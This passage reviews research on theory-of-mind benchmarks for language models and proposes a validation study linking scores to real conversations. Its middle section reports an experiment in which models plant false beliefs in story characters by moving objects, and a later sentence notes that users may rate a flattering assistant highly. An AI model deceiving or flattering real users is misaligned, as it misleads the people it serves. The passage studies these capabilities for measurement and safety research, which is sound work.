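Riemer and colleagues distinguish between predicting what others will do, which they call literal theory of mind, and adapting to them, which they call functional theory of mind. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors always chooses rock. A model with literal theory of mind will predict rock, but it needs functional theory of mind to respond by playing paper. If it predicts every move correctly but picks its own at random, it will win only a third of the rounds.

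Many open models predicted their partners' behaviour well but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partners followed very simple rules. Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory of mind benchmarks are "broken" because they can't directly test how a model adapts to a new partner. That criticism is too harsh for benchmarks meant only to measure prediction, but it is fair when people cite such scores as evidence that an assistant will respond well to its users. Adapting also takes more than theory of mind, because a model may understand its partner perfectly and still not work out which move wins.

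### Changing what someone believes

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tasked models with creating beliefs in other characters. They adapted ExploreToM, whose program already tracks who has seen what. The model receives one or more goals, such as making Liam believe that a folder is in the lobby when it is in the break room. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't talk to them. To succeed, it could put the folder in the lobby while Liam is there, send him out, and then move it to the break room.

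Each task also has a question version. There the model reads a story in which the goal has already been achieved and answers questions about where things are and what the characters believe. It passes only if it gets every question right. Slater and colleagues can therefore compare answering and acting on the same problems. These pass rates, calculated from their published counts, are for the 440 tasks that involve a false belief:

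| Model | Answering questions | Taking actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Forty people did the action tasks with a click-and-drag display, and their pass rate was between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Slater and colleagues admitted only people who had passed two simple practice tasks.

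Across the six models, the correlation between answering and acting is 0.81, almost entirely because the two Haiku models were bad at both. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.92, meaning that better answering went with worse acting. Four models are too few to conclude that skill at answering makes a model worse at acting, but the example shows that a benchmark can seem to predict behaviour when it only separates weak models from strong ones.

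Results on individual tasks were not much more informative. GPT-5 acted successfully in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73% of those where it had made a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%.

Slater and colleagues also found that the stronger models' success rates varied more than people's across settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. The standard deviation across the five settings was about five percentage points for GPT-5 and one for people. But with only 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of almost four points for GPT-5.

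The models and the people were all better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a positive signal for safety, but the difference may just reflect the extra work of hiding something from a character. They acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about when a model would choose to deceive anyone.

The task is also far simpler than dealing with a person. The characters go wherever the model sends them without asking why, and the model has no motive for influencing what they believe. Slater and colleagues started with a simple, controlled task so that they could add realistic features later.

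### What a validation study would need

The characters in SimpleToM and in Slater and colleagues' tasks are invented, and Riemer and colleagues' partners follow fixed policies, so these experiments can't show whether a benchmark score predicts how a conversation with a real user will go. To find out, researchers would need to test many models on theory of mind benchmarks, have the same people use every model for the same tasks, and compare the benchmark scores with how the conversations went. Participants should get the models in random order and not know which one they are using. Each model should be the same version, with the same instructions, as in the benchmark tests.

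Researchers need to be able to score the outcome without relying on the model or the benchmark. For example, they could tell a participant who is planning a trip that a museum opens on Mondays, and give the assistant a document showing that it doesn't. The participant would have no reason to ask about this. Scorers who don't know which model was involved could then check whether the assistant pointed out the mistake. Because the researchers planted the false belief, nobody would have to guess what the participant thought.

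Tasks that people bring themselves would be more realistic but harder to score. Researchers could count how often users correct the assistant's idea of what they meant. Alon and colleagues include a paper about SAMI, an agent that has introduced more than 11,000 users of an online master's programme to one another. Users often asked for corrections to what it had recorded about them. Some of those requests only reported a change, such as a move to another city, so researchers would have to separate them from real misunderstandings. Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect, but people may give high ratings to an assistant that flatters them.

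The precision of a correlation between benchmark scores and outcomes depends more on the number of models than on the number of users. If researchers tested 20 models and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. More users would make each model's outcome score more precise but would do little to narrow that interval. Several models from one company may also behave so similarly that they hardly count as separate cases.

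The analysis must also control for general ability, since a stronger model is likely to do better on both the benchmark and the conversations. A partial correlation estimates what is left once general ability is taken into account:

r(T,O | G) = (r(T,O) − r(T,G) × r(O,G)) / √((1 − r(T,G)²) × (1 − r(O,G)²))

*T* is the theory of mind score, *O* is the outcome with users and *G* is a measure of general ability, such as the average score on tests of mathematics and coding. Suppose that *T* and *O* correlate at 0.6, *T* and *G* at 0.8, and *O* and *G* at 0.7. The partial correlation between *T* and *O*, controlling for *G*, is then (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.09. Taken alone, the theory of mind score would look like a good predictor of the outcome, but general ability would predict it better, and the theory of mind score would add little once general ability was known.

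Researchers should also include tasks in which nobody has a false belief, such as converting a recipe to metric units. If the benchmark predicts success on those just as well, it isn't measuring anything specific to understanding people.

A smaller experiment could use one model instead of many. Sclar and colleagues made a small Llama model much better at ToMi by training it on ExploreToM stories. Researchers could let people use the model before and after such training, without telling them which version they had. They would also need a third version, trained on the same amount of unrelated material, in case any extra training changes how the model talks. If the ToMi score rose but the model still missed as many of its users' mistaken beliefs as before, a higher ToMi score would be no reason to expect better conversations.
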